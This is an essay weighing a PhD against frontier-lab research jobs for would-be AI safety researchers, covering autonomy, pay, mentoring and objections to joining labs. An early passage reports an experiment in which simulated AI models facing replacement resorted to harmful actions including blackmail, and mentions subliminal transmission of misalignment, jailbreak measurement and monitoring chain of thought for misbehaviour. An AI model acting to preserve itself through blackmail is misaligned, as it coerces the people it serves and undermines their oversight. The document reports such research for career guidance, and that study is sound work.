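# PhD or Industry Research Job for Aspiring AI Safety Researchers: Autonomy, Resources and Skills

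## What a PhD and a lab research job consist of

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do). Newcomers often choose between a PhD in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and a research job at a frontier lab. Frontier labs are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

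Anthropic runs a programme that pays outsiders to do safety research for four months, and two of its projects illustrate the work. In one, researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated corporate office, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When a model faced replacement, or had a goal that conflicted with the company's, it sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail. The other project studied "subliminal learning". Researchers had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after the researchers carefully filtered the data, but only if the teacher and student shared a base model.

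A PhD student or a frontier lab employee could have run either kind of experiment. They would have differed in how they came to the question, who checked their work, what computers they used and how much they earned.

### The PhD

A PhD is an apprenticeship in research that ends with a thesis. Applicants to the strongest machine learning programmes usually already have research experience, often including a published paper, and recommendation letters from professors they have worked with. Once admitted, they join the research group of a professor, who becomes their supervisor ("advisor" in the United States). The group also includes the professor's other students and postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD).

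In the 2024 essay *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan tell applicants to find out how good a researcher the supervisor is, how good a mentor, how interested in AI safety, and how much freedom students have to choose their projects. A famous professor can do badly on the last three. They advise visiting the group and asking its current students.

US doctoral students in computer science rarely pay their own tuition. They usually work as research assistants on a supervisor's grant, teach, or win a personal scholarship. The source of funding affects their autonomy because a grant, unlike most scholarships, is tied to a topic. Stanford (2026) found that the cost of a research assistant on its externally funded projects rose about 45 percent between 2016 and 2026, while federal grants to individual researchers fell behind inflation. A professor short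 of money presumably has more reason to put students on the work the grant describes. Scholarships would give students more freedom, but Hambrusch, Pollock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reversing the Computing Research Workforce Shortfall* that the main US government schemes for computing students are limited in number.

New students rarely start with their own ideas. In many well-run groups, according to Gleave and colleagues, they first work closely with a more senior student or a postdoc, learning to implement an idea, run the experiments and write up the result. After a year or two they move to their own projects. Supervisors comment on drafts, anonymous reviewers at conferences judge the papers, and a committee examines the thesis, which in machine learning is often several papers combined with an introduction. The student and supervisor generally decide between themselves what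 to publish, and both have a strong incentive to publish a lot because their careers depend on it.

An American PhD takes about five to six years and begins with courses alongside research, and many students enter straight from a bachelor's degree. A European PhD takes three to four years, has few or no courses, and often requires a master's degree. European students also often apply for a specific grant-funded post, on a topic the professor chose before advertising it. They finish sooner than American students, but they have less time to change direction and often less say in their initial topic.

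Adam Gleave, whose opinions the 2024 essay mainly reflects, did an American PhD. He was at the University of California, Berkeley, from August 2017 to December 2022 and interned at DeepMind in 2019, according to The Org's career profile *Adam Gleave*. His supervisor was Stuart Russell, a prominent advocate of AI safety, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded a scholarship for him, as Gleave recounts in the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. Few students have both a supervisor who cares about safety and their own funding, so Gleave's recommendation of a PhD may apply less to others.

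*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post for people interested in safety, points out that students can leave a PhD early if something better comes up, though this may upset their supervisor.

### Research jobs at frontier labs

Frontier labs hire researchers under several titles. Traditionally, a research engineer builds and runs experiments, while a research scientist proposes them and interprets the results. That distinction has weakened. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a 2026 advertisement, combines the two titles in one job. Anthropic gives research and engineering hires a single title, "member of technical staff", according to its *Join the team* page. Its *Shape how AI meets the world* page adds that engineers there do a lot of research and researchers do a lot of engineering. Google DeepMind keeps separate titles, but it offered the same salary range in *Research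 Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026).

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives examples of tasks, such as training language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to see how well the techniques hold up, and building tools to measure how effective new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) are. Google DeepMind's engineers also work with product teams to put safety research into use.

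In a lab research job, the company chooses the broad area of work. Anthropic describes its staff as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" and looks for people who prefer fast-moving collaboration to long solo projects, which is close to the opposite of a thesis. OpenAI wants alignment researchers who can work with high independence, but within a topic that the company has picked and can change. In *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, OpenAI warns that priorities change with evidence, risks and "organizational needs". A PhD student's priorities also change with the evidence, but they depend less on organisational needs, although a supervisor's grant deadlines may have a similar effect.

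A company researcher may have considerable freedom within an assigned topic. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* job covers one narrow subject, whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The person hired would still formulate the hypothesis, build and run the test, and decide what the evidence supports. Autonomy therefore has at least two parts, choosing the problem and choosing how to study it, and a company can choose the problem itself while leaving researchers much of the choice of method.

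Managers and colleagues review the work, and a result meant to change a product must pass a harder test. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the company's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports. A change that improves safety can damage any of the others, so Shah's team increasingly needs people who will "do the obvious thing and land it", more than people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

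The employer decides what gets published. OpenAI makes publishable research part of the job "when results advance the broader science of alignment", and Anthropic expects staff to contribute to papers, blog posts and talks, but neither company promises to publish any particular result. All of this is based on what employers tell applicants, and two teams at the same company may treat a junior researcher's ideas quite differently.

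### Internships, fellowships and other mixtures

Many people do some of both. The oldest arrangement is the internship, in which a PhD student spends a few months at a company, as Gleave did, and then returns to the thesis. Some professors hold joint appointments and work part of the week for a company, which sometimes brings their students into contact with its projects. In France, the CIFRE scheme lets a company employ a doctoral student for three years while a university supervises the thesis.

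Fellowships are newer and, for people entering AI safety, probably more important. A fellowship is a paid research placement with a mentor, usually lasting months. MATS, a nonprofit based around Berkeley and London, runs one that lasts 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, fellows typically work out a project with their mentor in the early weeks and present a poster at the end. They also have a research manager who tracks their progress, which few PhD students can count on. Residencies are similar but tend to run longer and take fewer people. One run with MATS accepts up to 30 people a year.

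Frontier labs also run fellowships. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose among them and shape the project, which falls somewhere between a supervisor's suggestion and a manager's assignment. Anthropic tells applicants that fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, and aim for a public result such as a paper. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar programme running from September 2026 to February 2027, and said fellows would not have access to its internal systems. A fellow at a frontier lab gets the company's mentors and some of its money for compute (the processing power used to train and run models), but works largely outside the company's internal systems.

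### What each route pays

Pay differs greatly between the two routes and varies a lot within each. Stanford's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions* lists the university's minimum pay for a half-time research or teaching assistant, the standard arrangement for a PhD student. Georgia Tech's minimum is less than half as much. Britain's main public funder raised its minimum in October 2026, according to *UKRI PhD Stipend Increase 2026* from the recruitment site Academic Jobs. Dutch universities treat PhD students as salaried employees, and the Dutch figure below is the same site's estimate.

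| Route | Usual length | Published pay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD, Stanford | 5–6 years | At least $58,460 a year (2026–27) |
| PhD, Georgia Tech | 5–6 years | At least $2,291 a month (2026–27) |
| PhD, United Kingdom (Academic Jobs) | 3–4 years | At least £21,805 a year, tax-free |
| PhD, Netherlands (Academic Jobs) | About 4 years | About €38,000 a year before tax |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals |
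| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | $3,850 a week |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | Open-ended | $174,000–$253,000 a year, plus bonus and equity |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | Open-ended | $250,000–$445,000 a year, plus equity |
| Anthropic, research engineer / scientist | Open-ended | $350,000–$500,000 a year, plus equity |

The bottom of Google DeepMind's range is about three times Stanford's minimum, and the bottom of Anthropic's is about six times. The British gap is wider. A job-board copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) lists a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, more than eleven times the minimum stipend, though the employee pays income tax and the student does not. The difference is roughly what someone who could get either offer would give up by choosing a PhD this year, but not what a new graduate would give up, because these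 jobs are for people with some experience.

### Research leads and research contributors

Much of the disagreement about the two routes comes down to whether a person wants to become a research lead or a research contributor. Gleave and colleagues, borrowing terms from Shah, define a research lead as someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. A research contributor mainly carries out ideas that other people chose. In a project like the one on subliminal learning, a lead would come up with the question of whether one model can pass a preference to another through plain numbers, and would decide what to try next if the effect vanished with a different base model. A contributor would write the code that generates the numbers, train the student models and check that the measurements are sound. The roles overlap, because a good contributor notices things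 that change the plan.

Leads depend heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Gleave and colleagues estimate that it typically takes around five years to acquire the skills and experience of a lead, about the length of an American PhD. They recommend a PhD for people who want to become leads, and a research engineering job on a great team for those who want to become strong contributors.

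First-year PhD students are mostly contributors, though, and frontier labs have leads of their own. The person hired for Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* role would shape the plan for future work and build the team to carry it out. Such roles are difficult to get because applicants may already need experience as a lead. For its *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* role (2026), Google DeepMind wanted two years' experience leading a research agenda.

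### Comparing the two

The choice between a PhD and a lab research job affects four things. Autonomy is how far researchers choose their own problems, methods and publications. Support covers mentoring, colleagues and the conditions that keep a person well enough to work. Resources are compute, access to models and money. Skills include the engineering needed to run experiments on the most advanced systems and the research taste needed to choose which experiments to run. Supervisors and teams vary so much on all four that averages may be of little use to an applicant. Gleave and colleagues argue that the best option within one route is usually far better than the median option in another.

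Even the averages are hard to interpret, because different kinds of people enter each route. A difference in outcomes may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who enters a route rather than from what the route does to them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people start a PhD and 100 take a company job, and that 70 of the PhD students and 20 of the employees had already published research. Suppose also that, on either route, half of those with earlier publications become leads, as do a tenth of those without. The PhD group then produces 38 leads (35 plus 3) and the company group 18 (10 plus 8). The PhD group produces about twice as many leads, even though the choice of route has no effect on anyone's chances in this example.

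Money and timing may sort people between the two routes before any training has taken place. Hambrusch and colleagues describe US students who take a well-paid internship in the summer after their third year and accept a full-time offer before they have considered a PhD. They report that between 2010 and 2023 the yearly number of domestic bachelor's graduates in computing grew by more than 65,000, while the yearly number of domestic PhD graduates grew by 433. They are arguing for a new scholarship programme, and their account of that summer draws on their own experience with students.

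Companies are selective too. OpenAI looks for strong hands-on experience with large models, so if its new hires are better engineers than second-year PhD students, many of them already were when they arrived. The two groups also overlap. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, so a comparison of industry researchers with people who did a PhD counts many of the same people on both sides.

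## What researchers who have taken each route argue

In March 2018 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a reason for doing a machine learning PhD when he said that his team would love to hire more people with that degree or equivalent experience (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). Later writers have argued more about how a PhD affects the person doing it. Adam Gleave, who finished one, thinks it is usually the best training for a research lead, while Jan Wehner, who quit one, advises people to try other things first. Others object to the frontier labs themselves, regardless of what a job there might teach.

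### Gleave's case for a PhD

Gleave thinks AI safety is short of research leads, and that someone who can develop a promising agenda and teach others to do the same can speed up the field substantially. But he noticed that many newcomers who wanted to become leads were taking engineering jobs or working independently instead of doing a PhD.

He thinks people cannot learn to have good ideas just by trying to have them. An aspiring research lead has to work on many projects, find out which ideas fail and choose better next time. Strong engineering or mathematics skills help because they let a researcher test more ideas, but the researcher still has to learn from the results.

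However, testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone gets about two answers a year, or ten over a five-year PhD. Gleave argues that an experienced mentor can tell immediately roughly how promising an idea is. A student who brought a new idea to most weekly meetings could get 200 of these judgements in the same five years.

The student also hears the reasons behind a supervisor's advice. Suppose a student wants to build a lie detector for language models by training a small program to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity. A supervisor who has seen similar projects fail might notice that most of the false answers in the training data are about geography, so the detector could learn to recognise geography instead of falsehood. The student can fix the plan that afternoon and will look for the same flaw in the next one.

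A mentor's judgement is only a prediction, and a student may pick up the mentor's blind spots too. Gleave therefore wants students to learn how as many good researchers as possible would judge an idea, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. Eventually they should start to disagree with their supervisor, which he takes as a sign that they are becoming leads. He says students surrounded by mediocre researchers will learn much less, and that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week.

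A company could presumably provide mentoring of this quality, and Gleave compares professors in top departments to senior team leads at the top industry labs. But he argues that supervisors and managers have different incentives. A supervisor's reputation depends partly on students publishing well-regarded papers as first author and getting good jobs, so the supervisor gains when students develop their own ideas. A company often sets its research agenda from the top, so a manager has less reason to let junior staff practise choosing problems.

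Gleave adds that most research leads at companies seem to have PhDs. This is weak evidence that PhD training helps people become research leads, because those who get PhDs may already have been more likely to lead research, and companies may have preferred applicants with the degree.

Gleave also values the time a PhD provides. A student can expect three to five years of funding in a moderately supportive environment, which is long enough to try at least two ambitious agendas that might fail. With a hands-off supervisor, the student can work on almost any topic. Gleave concedes that a lot of people waste the opportunity on low-risk, incremental work, and that some struggle without more structure.

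Gleave concedes that people often learn engineering faster and better in a company. He thinks even someone set on a PhD might benefit from a year or two as a research contributor first, and could then skip some of the apprenticeship at the start of the degree. He suggests checking that the job allows publication and will lead to a strong recommendation letter. He also warns that a PhD stipend feels like a raise to someone who has just finished a bachelor's degree, but like a massive pay cut to someone used to an industry salary.

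Gleave's most important concession for AI safety is that a PhD trains people very well to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. Students usually have to learn that elsewhere, for example at safety conferences, in shared offices with other safety researchers, or through an internship on a company's safety team. He suggests writing up the best ideas as one- or two-page proposals, then asking safety researchers whether the result would be useful and other AI researchers whether the project is feasible.

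This weakens the case for a PhD as training in research taste. A student whose supervisor is excellent but has no interest in safety could become very good at answering questions that matter little for safety.

Gleave also acknowledges that the field might not need many new agendas. If current approaches are nearly sufficient, the most valuable work may be implementing them at scale. Shah's team at Google DeepMind already seems to need this more than new ideas. Someone who agrees with that view has less reason to spend five years becoming a lead.

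### Bad methods and flawed supervisors

One commenter on Gleave's essay thought he had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach people to do research badly. The commenter wrote that students learn poor methods of inference, a writing style that aims to sound smart and a possessive attitude to ideas, and that they sometimes face incentives to commit fraud. In the commenter's view, almost any other job would be better preparation for a research career than a PhD without a supervisor who does clear, honest work.

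If the commenter is right, the weekly feedback Gleave recommends could make a student pick up a bad supervisor's habits faster.

Gleave accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that some research groups put publishing above everything else and ignore results that nobody can reproduce, and he said applicants should avoid them. But he thought a PhD taught useful habits even under an unimpressive supervisor. Students learn to compare a new method with a baseline (a simple existing method), to repeat experiments with different random seeds (arbitrary starting numbers that make each training run slightly different) and to report how uncertain their results are.

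These habits help researchers tell whether a finding is real. For example, a model might give harmful answers 10 percent of the time, but only 7 percent after one training run with a new safety technique. If further runs with other seeds give figures anywhere from 6 to 13 percent, the improvement may be due to chance. Gleave says that people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced mentor remarkably often omit such checks from their safety research. An experienced mentor at a company could teach the same habits, so this is a better argument against working alone than against taking a job on a strong team.

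Gleave said that most people he had seen study under flawed supervisors became fine researchers. He noted that they also learned from classes, postdocs, fellow students and peer review, but acknowledged that university admissions might explain much of their success.

### Wehner's case against a PhD

Wehner researched the safety and interpretability of language models as a PhD candidate at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. The staff profile *Jan Wehner* from IAPS, the policy institute where he now works, lists publications at two leading conferences and in a journal, so an inability to publish was not why he left. Wehner's *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* (2026) combines his own experience with arguments he heard from other people, and he is less confident that these apply outside Germany.

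Wehner's first complaint is that academic papers rarely change anything. A student may spend a year on a problem of no practical importance, or on a good method that never reaches anyone who could use it, while researchers in a company can put their solutions into practice directly. He makes an exception for fundamental research, which later breakthroughs build on. He may also be too optimistic about companies, where a good method can also stall before anyone uses it, judging by Shah's account of work on Gemini.

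Wehner also thinks that academics often do not know which problems are urgent. People at a company hear about safety failures as they happen and learn what evidence would convince the people in charge. Academics, he writes, often "stare at a wall, invent a problem" and then spend years on it. Many of them first ask whether an idea would make a popular paper, because papers bring citations and grants. Wehner accepts that working this way occasionally produces a breakthrough. Gleave similarly admits that academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact.

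Gleave and Wehner seem to disagree about feedback because they measure different things. Gleave measures the time until a mentor reacts to an idea. Wehner measures the time until a researcher learns whether the finished work succeeded, meaning that a conference accepted it or somebody adopted it, which can take years. Gleave therefore considers a weekly meeting with a supervisor a great advantage, while Wehner considers it rather little feedback. Wehner adds that the supervisor may not be an expert in the student's topic, and he compares peer review to a random number generator.

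In companies and nonprofits, he says, managers check in more often and colleagues work on the same project. But he thinks a great mentor matters more than any of this, which is closer to Gleave's view. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, based largely on conversations at a conference in Oxford, Madeleine L (2026) similarly argues that newcomers should do things with other people, because they need to revise their views as fast as possible. Employees and PhD students in close-knit groups can do this, but someone who works alone on either route will find it harder.

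Wehner agrees that PhD students usually have more freedom than employees, but that freedom depends on one person, the supervisor. Some professors hire a student for a fixed project, and others micromanage. Even a relaxed supervisor will probably block an idea they hate. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* is more optimistic and says that students often have nearly complete freedom to work on their own ideas. Students in a bad environment can often visit another research group or work from a safety hub in a city such as Berkeley, Boston or London.

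Limited compute and access to models also restrict students. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025) lists several kinds of research that benefit greatly from direct access to frontier models, including testing for the dangerous capabilities that a company's safety policy covers and building "model organisms". These are models built to show a type of misbehaviour so that researchers can try out safety techniques on it.

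Wehner regularly gave up on ideas because he thought he lacked the compute, but when a reader asked how much this mattered, he called it "a medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They then need someone with a larger budget to like the result and try the idea at scale. Interpretability, theory and benchmark creation depend less on compute, and a university may be able to afford small amounts of extra training on a frontier model.

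He also objects to the length of a PhD, especially for people who expect advanced AI soon. Before he started, he promised himself he would reconsider partway through. When he did, he was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed his work would have an impact, so he left. He thinks many more students should do the same, and that some stay because quitting feels like failure.

Wehner still accepts Gleave's central claim. He writes that people in a PhD can have ideas, watch them fail and slowly get better at judging them, and that they would not develop research taste if a boss simply told them what to work on. But he does not accept that researchers need the degree, and says the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. This is compatible with Gleave's impression that most leads have PhDs, and a junior engineer can't tell from either observation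 how likely they are to become a lead without one.

Wehner also gives practical reasons for a PhD. Good programmes are often easier to get into than a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit, and several years of stable employment can help with a visa. He also argues that a safety researcher who joins a PhD programme may add to the number of safety researchers in the field, because the place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety. A safety organisation would probably fill a job with another safety researcher if the first candidate turned it down, so taking the job may only change who does it.

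A commenter on Wehner's post thought he had undersold the PhD. The commenter argued that for someone without a PhD who wants to do research, a PhD is the easiest funding to get, and that students can still attend fellowships and training programmes during it. The commenter also recommended spending some time in a normal job first, to find out whether one is drawn to research or just to the familiarity of university life.

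### Applying before deciding

Researchers can apply for a PhD before deciding whether to do one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends this mainly to junior safety researchers who have finished a programme such as MATS and have no firm plans. An application takes between a few days and a few weeks of work and costs around $80 per university. Most American deadlines fall in December and courses begin the following September, so applicants have most of a year to see what other opportunities arise. An offer therefore has option value, because the applicant can decide later whether to take it up.

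That post's author had worked on technical safety for about a year before applying, and was unsure about doing a PhD throughout the process. Writing the application forced the author to work out which topics they found interesting, and led to useful conversations with professors. The author then received several good offers and gradually became more enthusiastic.

The post favours a PhD most clearly over independent research. A student has about as much freedom as someone living on short research grants, but also has a supervisor, collaborators, some compute and far more secure funding. The author concedes that a supervisor may be "net negative", though students at least get to choose theirs. The author takes no strong position on whether a PhD is better than a good job offer, and warns that a weaker programme may offer freedom and money without much support.

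### Objections to working at a frontier lab

Some researchers think people should avoid frontier labs even if the training there is excellent, because the companies are building something dangerous.

Jacob Coxon resigned from a research job at Anthropic in September 2026, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Riehl, 2026, *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*). *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that researchers at both companies were issuing warnings by then. A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next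 model.

Bengio says he dismissed warnings about AI for years because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He fears that people at the labs are now making the same mistake, though he does not accuse safety researchers of bad faith. He quotes Coxon's account of former colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible, even when they thought it might well end in disaster.

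Other critics say that safety research can itself speed up the race, and that safety researchers may help their company move faster even if they never work on its commercial products. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Research on how models work internally could also help a company build more efficient ones.

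This objection partly applies to a PhD too. If a student publishes a technique that makes models more useful, companies can adopt it. But the student does avoid working for a company, helping its reputation and depending on it for a salary.

One reply is that the companies building the most powerful systems have the greatest need for people who know how to make them safe. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and counts this among the real reasons to stay. Joe Carlsmith moved into industry after studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

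80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reviewed the question in 2023 and summed up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thought speeding up AI was probably harmful overall, because society would have less time to prepare. But it also thought a careful company at the front of the field could do a lot of good, and that jobs at the same company differed enormously. It said safety research and information security might mainly reduce risk. Unless people were very confident that the company was a force for good, it advised them to avoid work on making the training of very large models more efficient, and it was wary of marketing and fundraising.

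80,000 Hours expected a lab job early in a career to mainly benefit the employee, who would gain skills, contacts and a respected name on their CV but probably have little impact on the world, good or bad. This answers some of Bengio's worry, but it also weakens the most common reason for joining, since junior researchers who can't do much harm probably can't make the company much safer either.

80,000 Hours also reported that some experts warn employees can adopt their colleagues' views without hearing an argument that persuades them. It suggested that employees keep friends in the wider safety community and save enough to live on for 6 to 12 months, so that they can still leave. In 2023 it said the three leading labs seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". Coxon and Bengio have since reached a much harsher judgement, and anyone relying on the review should form their own view of the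 particular company.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier explain their decision to stay in universities more in terms of the public interest than their own consciences. Friends and colleagues have left Stanford, the University of Texas and other institutions. Chandar and Frazier call the result a "Silicon Tower", in which a few companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI. They warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build, and note that researchers inside the labs use models months ahead of anything the public has.

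Wehner would see the same fact as a reason to join a company, since that is where a researcher can find out what matters. Both conclusions can be right, because each researcher may learn more by moving to a lab while the public loses a little independent advice with every departure. One student who stays at a university makes little difference to that loss, and one who joins Anthropic after finishing a PhD only postpones it. Isola (2026), in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, tells his students that they may have more influence on the future by working in public than in secret, which is a more personal reason to stay.

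### Which of these claims evidence could settle

These two personal accounts show what can happen in a PhD and how widely PhDs vary. Wehner's shows that a student can publish at leading conferences and still conclude that the work has no impact, while Gleave's shows that a student can have, and enjoy, almost complete control over their time.

These accounts cannot show which experience is more common. Gleave had an outside scholarship, savings and a supervisor who cared about safety. In another forum discussion, a commenter who knew dozens of people who had spent time in PhD programmes said a huge number strongly regretted it and very few thought it had been a great idea. Both writers draw on people they know, who are not a random sample. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat (2025), who has worked in industry and spent four years as a PhD student at Oxford, says his views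 are biased by his research area and the opportunities he has had.

The writers also cannot know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Gleave might have become a lead at a company, and Wehner might have been just as unhappy in a badly managed team. Some of the writers have a stake in where researchers choose to work. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, and in his letter he invites researchers to work on safety there or at similar organisations. Carlsmith showed his post to communications staff at his old and new employers before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

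Several of the claims are nevertheless specific enough to test.

| Claim | Made by | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback from experienced mentors teaches people to choose better ideas | Gleave | Follow students with similar records but different amounts of mentoring, and have outside experts rate their later projects |
| People learn engineering faster in a company | Gleave | Give the same practical task to people on both routes at the start and again two years later |
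| Most academic safety papers have no practical effect | Wehner | Trace the safety techniques that companies use back to the people who developed them |
| Researchers do not need a PhD to become leads | Wehner | Compare promotion rates for contributors with and without PhDs who had similar experience when hired |
| Universities are losing expertise in AI | Chandar and Frazier | Count the researchers who leave, those who return and those who replace them |

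The claim that safety researchers should leave frontier labs is much harder to test. Historians might establish that a particular safety technique helped to sell a product, but nobody can rerun the past few years with fewer safety researchers at Anthropic to see whether the world would be safer. Even knowing all the effects would not settle whether it is morally acceptable to help a dangerous project in order to make it less dangerous. 80,000 Hours said it was hugely uncertain about the ethics and could easily change its mind.

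## Economic theory on freedom, pay and direction in research

Gleave argues that companies often set research agendas from the top, while supervisors gain when students develop their own ideas. The economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) studied a similar contrast in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, using a mathematical model to work out when research does better in universities or in companies. They had industries such as biotechnology in mind, but their model also helps a safety researcher decide how much freedom is worth.

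### The model

An idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product worth V. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that never moves the idea forward. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α and otherwise prefers the alternative because it is more interesting or prestigious. Neither the scientist nor the employer knows this preference in advance, because it depends on details that the scientist sees only after starting work.

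A university pays the scientist R, the salary they could earn in another profession, and lets them choose their approach. The idea then moves forward with probability αp. A company requires the practical approach, which raises the probability to p. With probability 1−α, the scientist would not have chosen that approach and dislikes the work as much as losing z in pay, so scientists ask the company for a salary of R + (1−α)z.

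Let Π be the value of succeeding at the current stage. At the last stage Π equals V, and at earlier stages it is the expected profit from the stages that remain. The expected profits are then:

- Company: pΠ − R − (1−α)z
- University: αpΠ − R

Subtracting the second from the first cancels R and gives the company's advantage, **(1−α)(pΠ − z)**. The company does better whenever pΠ, the expected gain from the useful work, exceeds z, the cost to a scientist who does not want to do it.

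Suppose a project has four stages, with V = 100, p = 0.4, α = 0.6, z = 4 and R = 0.2. The company pays 0.2 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.8, and the university pays 0.2. At the last stage the company expects 0.4 × 100 − 1.8 = 38.2, and the university expects 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 = 23.8. The company should therefore run stage 4, which makes success at stage 3 worth 38.2. The same calculation then applies to each earlier stage in turn.

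| Stage | Value of success (Π) | Expected profit, company | Expected profit, university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 38.20 | 23.80 |
| 3 | 38.20 | 13.48 | 8.97 |
| 2 | 13.48 | 3.59 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 3.59 | −0.36 | 0.66 |

The company should run the last three stages, but it would lose money on the first, so no company would start the project. A university can start it because its scientists are cheaper, even though they work on something else 40 percent of the time. If the university also ran the other three stages, the project would be worth about 0.07, compared with 0.66 if a company took over after stage 1.

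Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never worthwhile for a university to take over a project from a company at a later stage, even if some stages are much harder than others. They also prove that a project with enough stages will never start if only companies can do it.

Companies may also take over too early. The paper gives an eight-stage example in which several scientists can try each stage independently and academic scientists cost nothing. The best plan keeps the first three stages in universities and gives the project a 7.8 percent chance of success. If a company buys the idea after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent, because the company has to pay higher wages and hires fewer scientists.

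The paper then considers the case where the alternative approach is sometimes useful. A scientist who ignores the practical task may discover something that starts a new line of research. A company would still forbid such detours if the new line was too far from a product to be profitable at company wages. It therefore makes sense to leave ideas in universities longer when detours are likely to produce discoveries.

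### What the model means for one person

For someone choosing between offers, α is the chance that a team's agenda matches the one they would choose themselves. It varies between teams, even within one company.

Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 a year to avoid working full-time on problems they would not have chosen. The expected cost of taking orders is then $10,000 a year on a team where α is 0.9 and $70,000 on a team where α is 0.3. The researcher should want $60,000 more a year to join the second team, even if both teams have the same employer and job title.

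Managers don't always use their power to give orders. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google reportedly let some employees spend one day a week on their own research. In an extended version of the model, a manager must work to learn enough about a project to overrule the scientist. If the manager learns enough with probability λ, the scientist's expected cost is λ(1−α)z. For a researcher on the team where α is 0.3, the expected loss would fall from $70,000 to $35,000 if the manager learned enough only half the time.

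Managers have more reason to step in as a project gets closer to making money, so an exploratory team may become less free once its work matters to a product. The company also cannot commit to leaving scientists alone, because it agrees on their salary first and decides how closely to supervise them later. OpenAI warns applicants that its priorities may change. A university's promise of freedom may be more believable, partly because its administrators do not share in profits and so have little reason to interfere.

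Applicants will not know α exactly before they join, but they can estimate it by asking what the team's junior members worked on over the past year, who proposed those projects and what happened when someone wanted to change direction. An internship gives a better estimate.

### Evidence on whether scientists accept lower pay for freedom

The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. This is hard to check by comparing salaries across scientists, because the best scientists may get both more freedom and more money. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person.

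Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc at a leading university or medical centre. The main sample had 164 job offers made to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015). Stern recorded whether each employer let scientists publish, how strongly it encouraged them to do so, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral research.

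When Stern compared offers across different biologists, jobs with more scientific freedom seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could have been due to chance. When he compared offers made to the same biologist, the jobs with more freedom paid about 20 percent less. The result was similar when he looked only at jobs outside universities, so it does not just reflect low academic salaries.

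This is good evidence that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, but the sample was small and contained only biologists. Williams also points out that scientists might accept less money because publications help them get a better job later. The lower salary would then be partly an investment, which a researcher who planned to stay with one employer for good might not be willing to make.

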